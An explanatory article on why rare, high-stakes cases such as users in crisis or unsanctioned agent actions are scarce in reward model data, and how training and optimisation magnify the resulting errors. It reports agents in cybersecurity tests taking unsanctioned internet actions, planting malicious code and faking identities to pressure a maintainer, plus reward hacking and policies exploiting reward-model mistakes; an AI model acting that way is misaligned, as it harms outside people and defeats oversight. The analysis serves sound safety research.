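# Rare, High-Stakes Cases in Reward Model Training Data

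## What are reward models, and which cases are rare and high-stakes?

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores an AI system's responses. The score should predict how people would judge a response, or how well it meets a written standard. Developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers then train the AI system, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

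Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, such as writing a cover letter, finding a recipe, or fixing a spreadsheet. But occasionally someone writes in the middle of a suicidal crisis, or an AI agent with access to a company's files comes across data that it has no permission to delete. Such cases make up a very small share of any dataset drawn from ordinary use, so the reward model trains on few examples of them, and the policy can go wrong where a bad response would do the most harm.

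### From a comparison to a trained policy

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and training the policy.

Collection starts with a prompt and two responses to it, ideally sampled from a recent version of the model that the developer is training. An annotator reads both responses and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the mark together form a preference pair. Annotators often also record how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point and eight-point scales for this, but developers usually keep only which response was preferred. The preferred response only has to be better than the other one, so it may not be good. If both replies to a person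 in crisis are poor, the annotator still marks the less poor one as better, and the pair contains no example of a good reply.

To fit the reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. They then need a rule that connects two scores to one label. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. That chance is σ(difference), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The training loss for a pair follows directly:

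loss = −log σ(score of preferred response − score of rejected response)

If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, it assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss for that pair is 0.127. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.693. If the preferred response scores 2 points lower, the probability drops to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.127. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

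The loss formula has no term for the stakes of a label. If a reward model scores the rejected response 2 points above the chosen one, the pair adds 2.127 to the loss, whether the responses are cover letters or replies to a suicidal user. If one pair in a thousand concerns a crisis and all pairs have equal margins, the crisis pairs supply a thousandth of the total loss. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term requiring a larger score gap where annotators saw a larger difference between responses, but Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped it after its benefit shrank. Ordinary preference pairs don't record the severity of a harm, but some datasets do. PKU-SafeRLHF, which *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses in its experiments, sorts harms into 19 categories and three levels of severity.

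Casper and colleagues give an example of how comparisons fail to record how much better one option is than another. An evaluator always values actions of type A at 1. They value actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook their merit in the other 60% and value them at 0. A wins most of the comparisons, so the fitted reward favours A, although B is worth 4 on average. Comparisons can also hide rare, severe harm. A style of reply that is slightly better 99 times in 100 and disastrous once will win 99% of its comparisons, and the reward model will score the whole style highly unless it can identify the disastrous reply by some feature of the text.

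In the last step, the policy writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy's output probabilities diverge from those of the starting model. Without that penalty, language models often drift into nonsensical text, an extreme case of overoptimisation, in which the score rises while true quality falls. No person checks the individual responses at this stage. If the reward model scores bad responses too highly in one kind of case, training pushes the policy towards those responses every time that kind of case comes up.

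### Human pairs, AI labels and rubrics

Developers in 2025 and 2026 built reward signals from human comparisons and other sources, and scarcity takes a different form in each. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a model in NVIDIA's Nemotron family, describes a typical mixture. It combines HelpSteer3 (a set of human-annotated pairs), part of a public collection of votes from Arena (a website where visitors compare two chatbots), and a "synthetic safety blend". The project's reward model is a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before scoring them. According to Lambert, other leading developers have not made public how much they rely on human labels. The shortage is simplest in human-annotated pairs, because few dangerous conversations reach an annotator.

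Developers can also manufacture pairs rather than wait for real emergencies. For harmful prompts, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used a safe answer as the preferred response and an unsafe answer as the rejected one. The unsafe answers came either from jailbreak templates (wording designed to get round a model's safety training) or from prompting the model directly and keeping what a moderation classifier flagged. For harmless prompts, the rejected response was a needless refusal, so that the reward model would not favour over-refusal (turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones). The resulting data can still miss kinds of harm that are absent from the starting prompts or that the classifier fails to detect.

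AI systems supply labels as well as responses. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) states that Claude uses a written account of its intended values to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. These labels are cheap to produce, so their number is hardly the constraint. It is unclear whether the model labels unusual cases correctly, and if it mislabels one, it will probably mislabel every similar case.

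A rubric replaces the single overall judgement with a list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the reward as a weighted sum of a judge's scores on each criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) trains a small model this way on prompts from a set of 402, with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria per prompt, all curated by experts. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model writes the criteria instead, using a prompt and seven existing responses ranked by quality to produce three to five criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5.

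If none of the seven responses contains a rare dangerous behaviour, the model that writes the rubric is unlikely to include a criterion for it. Even when a rubric includes a safety criterion, its weight can be too small. For example, a rubric might have one safety criterion of weight 5 and four criteria of style and completeness at weight 3 each. Under a plain weighted sum, an unsafe reply that meets the other four scores 12 of 17 points, while a safe reply that misses two of them scores 11. Rubrics can also be limited by the shortage of human comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains its rubric writer partly on whether the resulting rubric ranks the report that annotators preferred above the one they rejected, so the rubrics get no direct human check on cases those comparisons don't cover.

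### Three kinds of rarity

Rare prompts are the most familiar kind of rare case. In most collections of text, a few common types of request make up the bulk (the head), and a very large number of other types each appear seldom (the tail). A message from a user in crisis and a question about tuning a Baroque lute both belong to the tail, but a reward model that misjudges lute advice does little damage. Coverage, the share of training data that falls on a given kind of prompt or response, therefore matters mainly for the parts of the tail where mistakes have serious consequences. Casper and colleagues say that feedback data should ideally resemble real use but contain extra examples that are difficult for the reward model. They observe that, in practice, conversations with users do not reliably match any particular distribution.

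A response can be rare even when the prompt is ordinary. For example, a user might ask an agent to free up disk space. In nearly every run the agent deletes temporary files, but once in 10,000 runs it deletes a backup that it had no permission to touch. If a developer samples two responses for each comparison, about one pair in 5,000 will include that deletion. Collecting a thousand more pairs on disk clean-up will probably yield none that contain it, so annotators will be choosing between acceptable clean-ups. The training data should still include the deletion, even though the policy seldom produces it. If the reward model scores it well, perhaps because it frees disk space, reinforcement learning can make it common.

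The remaining kind of rarity concerns the annotators, who are not a cross-section of users. OpenAI has reported that about half of one group were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were between 25 and 34 years old. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77%, among annotators and between annotators and researchers, and warn that a single reward model fitted to everyone will favour the majority. For high-stakes cases, this matters when the minority view would have changed the label. If one annotator in twenty recognises a slang phrase as a reference to self-harm, the other nineteen may well mark a breezy reply as the better one. In other cases, the scarcity of some annotators' views raises the question of whose preferences a model should follow, which is important but separate from the harm a single bad response can do.

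### How a tiny share of cases can dominate the harm

A high-stakes case is one in which a bad response does far more harm than usual. In an invented but not outlandish example, 1,000 of a million conversations (0.1%) are high-stakes, and a bad response in one of them does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary bad response. If the policy responds badly in 5% of both kinds of conversation, it makes 49,950 ordinary mistakes, which do 49,950 units of harm, and 50 high-stakes mistakes, which do 500,000 units, about ten times as much.

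An overall error rate barely changes when a policy gets worse only at high-stakes cases. If the policy fails in 10% of them instead of 5%, its overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.005%, while total harm nearly doubles. Eliminating every ordinary mistake would reduce the error rate to almost zero but cut total harm by only about 9%.

The conclusion depends on how many times more harm a mistake on a rare case does than an ordinary mistake, and nobody has measured that ratio. If one case in a thousand is rare and high-stakes, the two kinds of mistake do equal total harm when the ratio is 999. Below that, ordinary mistakes do more harm in total, and a developer would be right to worry about them first. If the frequency is one in 100,000, the ratio would have to reach about 100,000 before mistakes on rare cases did more harm in total.

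### Average performance and catastrophe

Multiplying an error's harm by its frequency assumes that enough good outcomes can make up for a bad one. *Low stakes alignment*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes when that assumption holds. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only a system's average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The system may then handle a new kind of input badly at first, but retraining corrects it before it does much damage. He roughly divides the problem of aligning AI into low-stakes alignment and handling catastrophes.

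In his formal version, the low-stakes goal is that the system's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, grows no faster than ρ × k × √T. Here ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause, k is the delay before new data take effect, measured in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. He argues, but does not prove, that this is a reasonable target for neural networks. In the example, if ρ is 10,000, the delay is as short as possible, and there are a trillion conversations, the permitted shortfall is 10 billion units out of roughly 11 trillion at stake, or less than 0.1%, leaving constant factors aside. A system that meets this goal performs very well on average, but it could still fail a million times at the maximum loss of 10,000 units each.

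Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event that is unacceptable even once. It measures a system by the probability of a catastrophe and by the reward the system earns if none occurs, and a higher reward does not offset any of that probability. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the related point that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare, very harmful events.

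Many of the cases that concern reward models fall between these extremes. A developer can estimate, however uncomfortably, how bad it is to mishandle a medical question, and can then give such questions more weight in training. Where even one failure seems unacceptable, extra weight on past examples is not enough, and somebody has to look for failures before they happen. Christiano assumes a judge who can tell whether any record of a system's behaviour is catastrophic, even if the situation never took place, so that training can use invented cases. Searching all possible situations would take exponentially long, so he suggests training an adversary to provoke failures, though he doubts that this would suffice on its own. He also doubts that a human judge would be good enough for powerful systems, whose catastrophic actions might look harmless. A reward model acting as the judge would face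 the same difficulty, and its training data would contain very few catastrophic examples.

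## How rare are these cases in real use and in preference data?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% write something that explicitly indicates suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The shares of messages are smaller, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% for emotional attachment. Some messages fall into more than one category, so the three together make up at most 0.09% of all messages.

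Even 0.07% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people, as the technology newsletter Platformer calculated. For reward model data, the share of messages is more useful than the share of users, because a random sample of traffic is a sample of messages, and people in crisis also ask about recipes and homework. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

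OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, and that small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare. Suppose a million messages include 100 with real signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the other messages will raise about 1,000 false alarms. A team that counted flags would report a rate of 0.109% instead of 0.01%. Halving the false alarm rate would lower the reported rate to about 0.059% with no change in the users. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful fraction of the real cases, but its post gives no error rates. It seems safest to read 0.01% as an order of magnitude.

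Newer percentages are hard to find. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) calls high-risk cases "uncommon" and gives no new prevalence figures. It does describe cases that a count of single messages would miss, where a request can look ordinary until someone reads it alongside signs of distress from earlier in the conversation or from a separate one. A question about the dose of a common painkiller might be such a request. An annotator who sees only that question and two replies will treat it as a routine medical query.

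The figures also cover only mental health, so they leave out other high-stakes cases such as medical emergencies, domestic violence and requests for help with weapons.

### What a random sample would contain

If a developer drew prompts at random from traffic like ChatGPT's, the expected number of cases would be the share of messages that are such cases multiplied by the number of preference pairs. At a share of 0.01%, 100,000 pairs would contain about 10 cases, though the count would usually vary between 4 and 16 by chance. With 10,000 pairs, the expected number is one, but the probability of getting none is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 0.37.

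| Signs in the message | Share of messages | Expected cases in 10,000 pairs | Chance of no case in 10,000 pairs | Expected cases in 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 1 | 37% | 10 |
| Emotional attachment | 0.03% | 3 | 5% | 30 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 5 | 0.7% | 50 |

A developer would need about 30,000 random pairs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case of psychosis or mania. Collecting 1,000 such cases would take around 10 million pairs.

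Ten cases may also include very few bad responses. Suppose the policy mishandles 5% of these conversations, as in the invented example earlier. If the developer samples two responses to each prompt, the chance that one is good and the other bad is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, which is about one pair in ten. Nearly all the other pairs would compare two acceptable replies, and their labels would mostly reflect tone, length or thoroughness.

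The ten would also have to represent very different situations. OpenAI's post includes a sample conversation with a user who believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Someone who has barely slept for a week and is about to put their savings into a business needs a different reply. A reward model that scores one of these cases correctly won't necessarily score the other correctly.

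### What open preference datasets contain

Developers build preference datasets from several sources and often favour tasks on which they want the model to improve, so the datasets are not random samples of chatbot traffic. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) analysed five open collections used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. These pairs have the same form as reward model data, but developers may use a different mixture to train a reward model.

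A language model sorted the prompts in four of the five collections into 12 task categories; the fifth collection contains only code. Requests for information made up 51% of HelpSteer, 49% of UltraFeedback, 38% of TuluDPO and 37% of ORPO. Mathematics was the second most common category, with 29% of ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues describe editing, role playing, brainstorming and planning as underrepresented, at 2–6% each. At 2%, a collection of 100,000 pairs would hold 2,000 examples of a task, 200 times as many as a random sample of that size would hold for psychosis and mania.

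Task categories indicate little about stakes. "How many of these tablets can I take?" and a question about Roman roads are both requests for information. Djuhera and colleagues did label each example for safety, but they put the results in an appendix and described the safety distribution as low-impact. That was reasonable, since they wanted to explain performance on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code. But a developer who chose data by those benchmarks could remove every crisis conversation without lowering any score.

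The same model also rated how well the prompts were written, and it found more than 75% good or excellent in every collection except HelpSteer. Djuhera and colleagues attribute the high ratings to filtering by the collections' curators. People in distress often write messages that are fragmentary or leave out what they want. If curators keep only clear and complete prompts, they may discard some of the few crisis messages they have.

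### Datasets built around harm

Safety datasets, such as the widely used PKU-SafeRLHF, are built to include harmful material, so it is far more common in them than in real traffic.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) used it to compare DPO with methods that alter a model's internal activations. The paper kept only pairs with one response explicitly marked safe and the other marked unsafe, which left 5,406 of the original 63,094 pairs, or 8.6%. At least one in twelve of the original pairs therefore contains an unsafe response, which is a very high share compared with everyday chatbot use.

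If Guan and colleagues applied no other criterion, each of the remaining 57,688 pairs contains either two safe responses or two unsafe ones. A reward model can learn from these pairs which of two dangerous answers is worse, or which of two harmless answers is more helpful, but they don't contrast an acceptable response with an unacceptable one. Guan and colleagues also trained a small language model with DPO and found that it resisted a jailbreak better when trained on the filtered pairs than on the original data. They trained no reward model on either set, so the result is only suggestive for reward models.

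The total is also much smaller for any particular type of harm. Guan and colleagues found 787 safe-against-unsafe pairs for cybercrime, counting only pairs labeled both "Cybercrime" and "Privacy Violation". They found 1,571 pairs for physical harm, which also included violence, human trafficking and animal abuse. The largest group, with 2,316 pairs, combined insults, discrimination, psychological harm and mental manipulation. A pair can belong to more than one group.

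These labels mostly describe familiar kinds of harmful content. Psychological harm might include a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusion, but none of the labels seems to cover an agent that deletes a backup without permission. A reward model could therefore train on thousands of examples of insults and violence without any that resemble the failure that matters in a particular product.

### Failures by robots and software agents

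For systems that take actions, recordings of bad behaviour are scarce even when the tasks are common. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that this scarcity has led reward models for robots to score behaviour too highly. Robots usually learn by imitating expert demonstrations, so the makers of robot datasets often throw failures away. Collecting failures deliberately takes time and can damage the hardware or hurt someone.

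Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on videos of real robots. ReWind trains on successful demonstrations and on artificial failures made by altering those demonstrations. Dopamine is a vision-language model (one that processes images and text) that its developers trained further to estimate a robot's progress. GVL asks a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to score the video. For each task, they compared each reward model's ranking of several attempts with the ranking implied by a human evaluator's scores. The reward models ordered 72–77% of pairs of attempts correctly when the task was picking up and placing objects, but 52–62% when it involved tools, where guessing would give 50%.

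The individual errors fit Tian and colleagues' argument. In one recording, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching a nearby bowl. The lid hit the bowl, yet all three reward models gave the attempt high scores. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models reward visible progress and give too little weight to damage along the way. They also consider whether the models fail because they lack force and touch signals, but respond that people can judge these attempts accurately without them.

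However, the evidence that missing failures caused the errors is indirect. Tool use is harder to judge than picking up a cup, whatever the training data. Tian and colleagues also put examples of failure into GVL's prompt rather than retraining a reward model with more failures. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding video raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of a failed attempt raised it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. They drew the examples from the tasks they were testing, so the gain may be smaller for failures that nobody has recorded.

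Tian and colleagues consider bad data abundant and easy to obtain for language models, in contrast to robots. That is true of toxic text and faulty reasoning, which a developer can generate in large amounts. It is less clear for software agents that carry out many-step tasks with internet access. A developer can run them in parallel, but a serious failure may appear only in unusual circumstances, and provoking it can affect people outside the test.

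The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered such failures during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

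Ten of 122 runs is about 8%, but that isn't a rate for ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters against misuse) and deliberately allowed internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its intended scope. The rate also varied by model. Incidents occurred in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models.

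The runs weren't independent either. Later agents found and used instructions and accounts that one agent had left on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in six of the 141,006 runs examined, or about one in 23,500. That rate is nearly 2,000 times lower than the one AISI found in a much smaller review, but the two organisations counted different behaviour under different conditions. Anthropic's count was also incomplete. The company later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed, and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

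If one run in 23,500 did contain such a failure, 100,000 preference pairs with two runs each would include about eight or nine examples. That is close to the figure for psychosis and mania, but annotation would take much more work. An annotator can read two chatbot replies in about a minute, whereas an agent's run may have many steps, with the harmful action somewhere in the middle.

### What laboratories don't publish

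Outsiders can't tell how far laboratories have corrected these shortages in their data. Djuhera and colleagues note that the developers of most frontier models do not disclose the preference pairs they selected. OpenAI published the share of ChatGPT messages that show signs of a crisis and said it had trained its models to respond better to them, but it did not give the share of such cases in its training data. The two shares could be very different, because a developer can collect or write crisis conversations for training.

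A laboratory could answer much of this question by publishing a short table, without releasing any conversations. For each kind of harm, the table would list the number of distinct prompts and the number of pairs that contrast an acceptable response with a harmful one. Counting prompts separately matters because 1,000 pairs built from 20 prompts cover far fewer situations than 1,000 pairs built from 1,000 prompts.

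The total volume of human feedback is a poor guide to how many of these cases preference data contains. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges through Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. If 0.01% of those exchanges had shown signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 13,300 exchanges, though not necessarily 13,300 preference pairs. The actual share could be lower, because contractors are at work and probably write during a real emergency less often than ChatGPT's users do. It could also be higher if their instructions ask them to act out emergencies.

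Anthropic itself seems to have had no running count of one kind of dangerous conversation. According to The Next Web, the setting that stopped the company's bioweapon filters from blocking contractors' messages also turned off the logging of flagged messages. Someone would have had to search the raw transcripts to find those messages later.

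## Why do reward models go wrong on rare cases, and what follows in training?

Training does not make up for a shortage of dangerous conversations in the data, because the average loss weights cases by frequency and not by stakes. Training can therefore give up accuracy on a rare case for small gains on common ones. Suppose a dataset has 999 everyday pairs and one pair about a crisis, and a small change to the reward model's parameters would raise the scores of cheerful replies everywhere. The change lowers the loss on each everyday pair by 0.01 and raises the loss on the crisis pair by 2. The total loss falls by 7.99, so training makes the change, even if the reward model then prefers the cheerful reply in the crisis.

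A large reward model can often avoid this trade-off because it has enough parameters to learn that cheerfulness suits a recipe request but not a suicide threat. Its scores for crises then depend on the few crisis labels it was trained on, and so few labels can easily favor the wrong responses.

### One label with nothing to correct it

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how much damage a single label can do, using an example with three options, which can stand for three responses to the same prompt. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 each have 0. Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they pick option 1 over either of the others with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 2, but only one of options 1 and 3.

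The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the first score gap. Option 1 wins about 731 of them, so the best-fitting gap is log(731/269), or 1.0, which is correct. Chance would rarely move that estimate by more than about 0.14.

Only one comparison involves option 3, and the annotator has a 0.27 probability of picking it over option 1. If the annotator picks option 3, the loss on that pair is 0.127 when the reward model scores option 3 two points above option 1, 0.0067 when the gap is five points, and 0.000045 when it is ten. A wider gap always lowers the loss, and no other comparison pulls option 3's score back down. If training continues until the loss can fall no further, the gap becomes infinite. A policy trained to maximise the score will then always produce option 3, which is worth nothing, even though the dataset holds a thousand sound comparisons in which option 1 usually won.

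When the single label is right, the gap also becomes infinite, but in the other direction. The policy picks the right option, but the reward model's complete certainty about option 3 is based on only one label.

Zhu and colleagues prove a general version. For any number of comparisons n above 500, they construct a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted reward model's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large margin. In the same construction, a policy that always chooses the top-scoring option loses the whole available reward of 1. The 0.09 is the product of two probabilities. Each comparison has a 1/n chance of being between options 1 and 3, so the chance that exactly one of the n comparisons is between them is at least 0.36. The chance that the annotator then picks option 3 is at least 0.26.

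The setting is narrow because it has only one prompt and the reward model is a table with a separate score for each option, so nothing it learns about one option carries over to another. The setting also assumes that the rare comparison becomes rarer as the dataset grows. If its frequency stayed fixed instead, the fitted scores would converge to the true ones as data accumulated. For example, a million comparisons at the original rate would include about 1,000 between options 1 and 3, and the problem would disappear.

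Real tails are harder to cover with data because they contain many kinds of case. If 20 options each appear in a single comparison with option 1, and each label has a 73% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one label favors the wrong option is 1 − 0.73^20, or 99.8%, and one such error is enough for the policy to go wrong.

Developers rarely minimise the loss completely and often stop after one or two passes over the data. Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping early helps. If all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent on the whole dataset makes each option's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example with the wrong label, option 1 has about 731 wins and 270 losses, for a net 461. Option 3 has one win and no losses, for a net 1, so the policy picks option 1. But the policy would still pick option 1 if option 3 really were better, perhaps because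 it was the one reply that a suicidal user needed. Early stopping limits the damage from wrong rare labels by reducing the influence of all rare labels, including correct ones.

Zhu and colleagues also trained neural reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to label the data and treated its scores as the true reward. With standard training, the reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, and the true reward of policies trained on them began to fall after a few thousand steps. Gradually softening the labels reduced both problems. However, the experiment did not separate rare pairs from common ones, so it can't show that rare pairs caused the overfitting. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the labels may also contribute.

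### How optimisation magnifies a small error

A policy can turn out badly even when the reward model's average error is tiny, because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highly, including responses that score highly by mistake. Under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy for a given reward model has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × e^(λ × score)

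Here λ is the strength of optimisation, and a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain harmful response once in 10,000 attempts. That response should score 5 points below all the others, but the reward model scores it 5 points above them. On data drawn from the starting policy, this 10-point mistake adds only 0.001 to the average error. The probability of the harmful response rises from 0.01% to 1.5% with λ at 1, and to 69% with λ at 2.

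A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. The same harmful response would then appear about 0.16% of the time with 16 samples and 9.5% with 1,000.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues analyse this problem, which they call error-regret mismatch, in a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2025. It occurs when a reward model has a low average error on its training distribution, but the policy that scores highest under that model has high regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

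Their definition of safe data rules this out. They set a limit ε on the reward model's average error, as a fraction of the range of true rewards, and a limit L on regret. A data distribution is safe if every reward model within the error limit leads to a policy with regret below L. They assume that training finds the best policy for each reward model. A single reward model within the error limit that leads to regret of L or more makes the distribution unsafe, even if ordinary training would almost never produce that model.

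Any distribution that covers every possible response is safe if ε is small enough. Fluri and colleagues prove that it suffices for ε to be below

(1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns ÷ range of rewards) × minimum coverage × L

A return is the total reward a policy collects over time, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before it. Minimum coverage is the share of the data on the least-covered combination of situation and action (for a chatbot, a prompt and a response). If a problem has one situation and no later steps, γ is 0 and the two ranges are equal, so the bound reduces to minimum coverage × L/√2. If minimum coverage is 0.0001 and the permitted regret L is 0.1, the average error must stay below about 0.000007.

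An error of 7% of the reward range on the least-covered response alone would use up that whole allowance. Even a reward model with an average error of 1% has about 1,400 times the allowed error. The bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible, so a better proof could not relax it much.

Developers can't usually reach such a low error, so it is more realistic to fix ε first and ask which distributions are then safe. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and the responses it produces together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model could then give those responses the highest scores and match the true rewards everywhere else. Its average error would stay below ε, but the high-regret policy would score best.

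Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot whose reward model is trained to reward refusals when users ask how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in many styles, and at least one will be very rare in the training data. Their example is an answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. The reward model could score that style highly with almost no effect on its training error, and the policy could learn to use it.

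A corollary shows that some problems have no safe data distribution, although adding cat emojis to the data would fix that example. Suppose there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them ever produce the same response. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100%, so with ε at 0.01 and 100 such policies, at least one must receive 1% or less, however the developer divides the data. Fluri and colleagues argue that language models plausibly meet this condition, because harmful answers can be written in many styles.

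The penalty for moving away from the starting policy does not remove the problem either. Under the formula above, with λ at 1, a response with a starting probability of one in 10,000 has to score about 9.2 points above the others to become as probable as all of them together. A mistake of that size adds about 0.0009 to the average error. A response with a starting probability of one in a million needs a gap of 13.8 points, but that mistake adds only 0.000014. So the rarer the response, the less the average error rises from a mistake large enough to make that response common. In a related result for RLHF, Fluri and colleagues prove that data drawn from the starting policy are unsafe, even with the penalty, if every prompt has at least one bad response that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

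These results are more informative about rare responses than about rare prompts. Regret is an average over prompts, so a policy that mishandles 0.01% of conversations can still have low regret, unless the true reward for those failures is extremely low.

### Does real training reach the worst case?

Fluri and colleagues call their results "weak evidence" that current alignment techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. They do not address how likely training is to produce a bad reward model, and they expect neural networks to do better than the worst case, as networks do in many other settings. For example, a network that has learned to penalise bomb instructions in English, French and Korean may well penalise them when cat emojis separate the words, even if no training pair looks like that.

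The policy may also never find the reward model's mistakes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, compare a policy trained on a faulty reward with one trained on the true reward, where the two rewards differ only on a set of initially improbable responses. They prove that the two policies stay within a distance δ of each other up to training time T if the starting probability of that set is at most

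2δ / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

Δ is the largest error in the reward. Each response corresponds to a list of numbers, and B is the largest norm among those lists, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. T is a theoretical measure of training time that doesn't translate directly into training steps. If B and Δ are both 1 and δ is 0.01, the guarantee covers sets with a starting probability of up to one in 7,400 when T is 0.5, but only up to one in 1.1 million when T is 1.

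This is compatible with the results on error-regret mismatch because Fluri and colleagues assume that training continues until it finds the best policy for the reward model, whereas Shang and colleagues limit how long it runs. A response's initial rarity gives less protection as the developer optimises more heavily. The proof by Shang and colleagues uses a simplified policy and a single prompt, so it covers rare responses but not rare prompts.

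Even when a prompt is rare, the damaging response to it may be quite common. The sleepless user from the earlier example is about to put their savings into a business, and an enthusiastic reply to a business plan is ordinary for a chatbot. If the reward model fails to recognise the signs of mania and rewards enthusiasm, the policy can exploit the mistake without discovering any unusual behaviour.

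Shang and colleagues also find that a score that is too low usually does no harm, because training moves the policy away from such responses anyway. It can even help if it keeps the policy away from a mediocre response that would slow its progress. But it does harm when the response is the best one. A careful reply to someone in crisis may be both the best response and rare in the reward model's training data, so scoring it too low would be harmful.

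Some experiments suggest that reward models that judge familiar data well do not reliably judge unfamiliar data well. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measured how accurately reward models ranked responses from an existing dataset and responses from the policy they would train. Reward models that did well on the dataset but poorly on the policy's responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores without doing what the developer wants. The paper tested ordinary responses rather than dangerous ones, but rare dangerous responses may also differ from the training data.

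*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether rewording a text without changing its meaning can reverse a reward model's preference. It used only pairs that the reward model had originally ranked correctly, and in one type of test it rewrote the text up to 15 times to find a reversal. One type of change reversed the preference in 92.5% of 1,580 cases, but the reward model in that test had been deliberately poisoned, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. The search was also adversarial, so it can show that misleading wordings exist but not how often a real user or policy would produce one.

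Similar evidence comes from robotics. GVL uses a general-purpose model to score videos of robots and doesn't depend on a small set of robot demonstrations. Tian and colleagues still found that it misjudged safety and quality failures, which they attribute to the scarcity of such failures in the model's pretraining data. If they are right, very broad training doesn't guarantee good judgement of rare failures.

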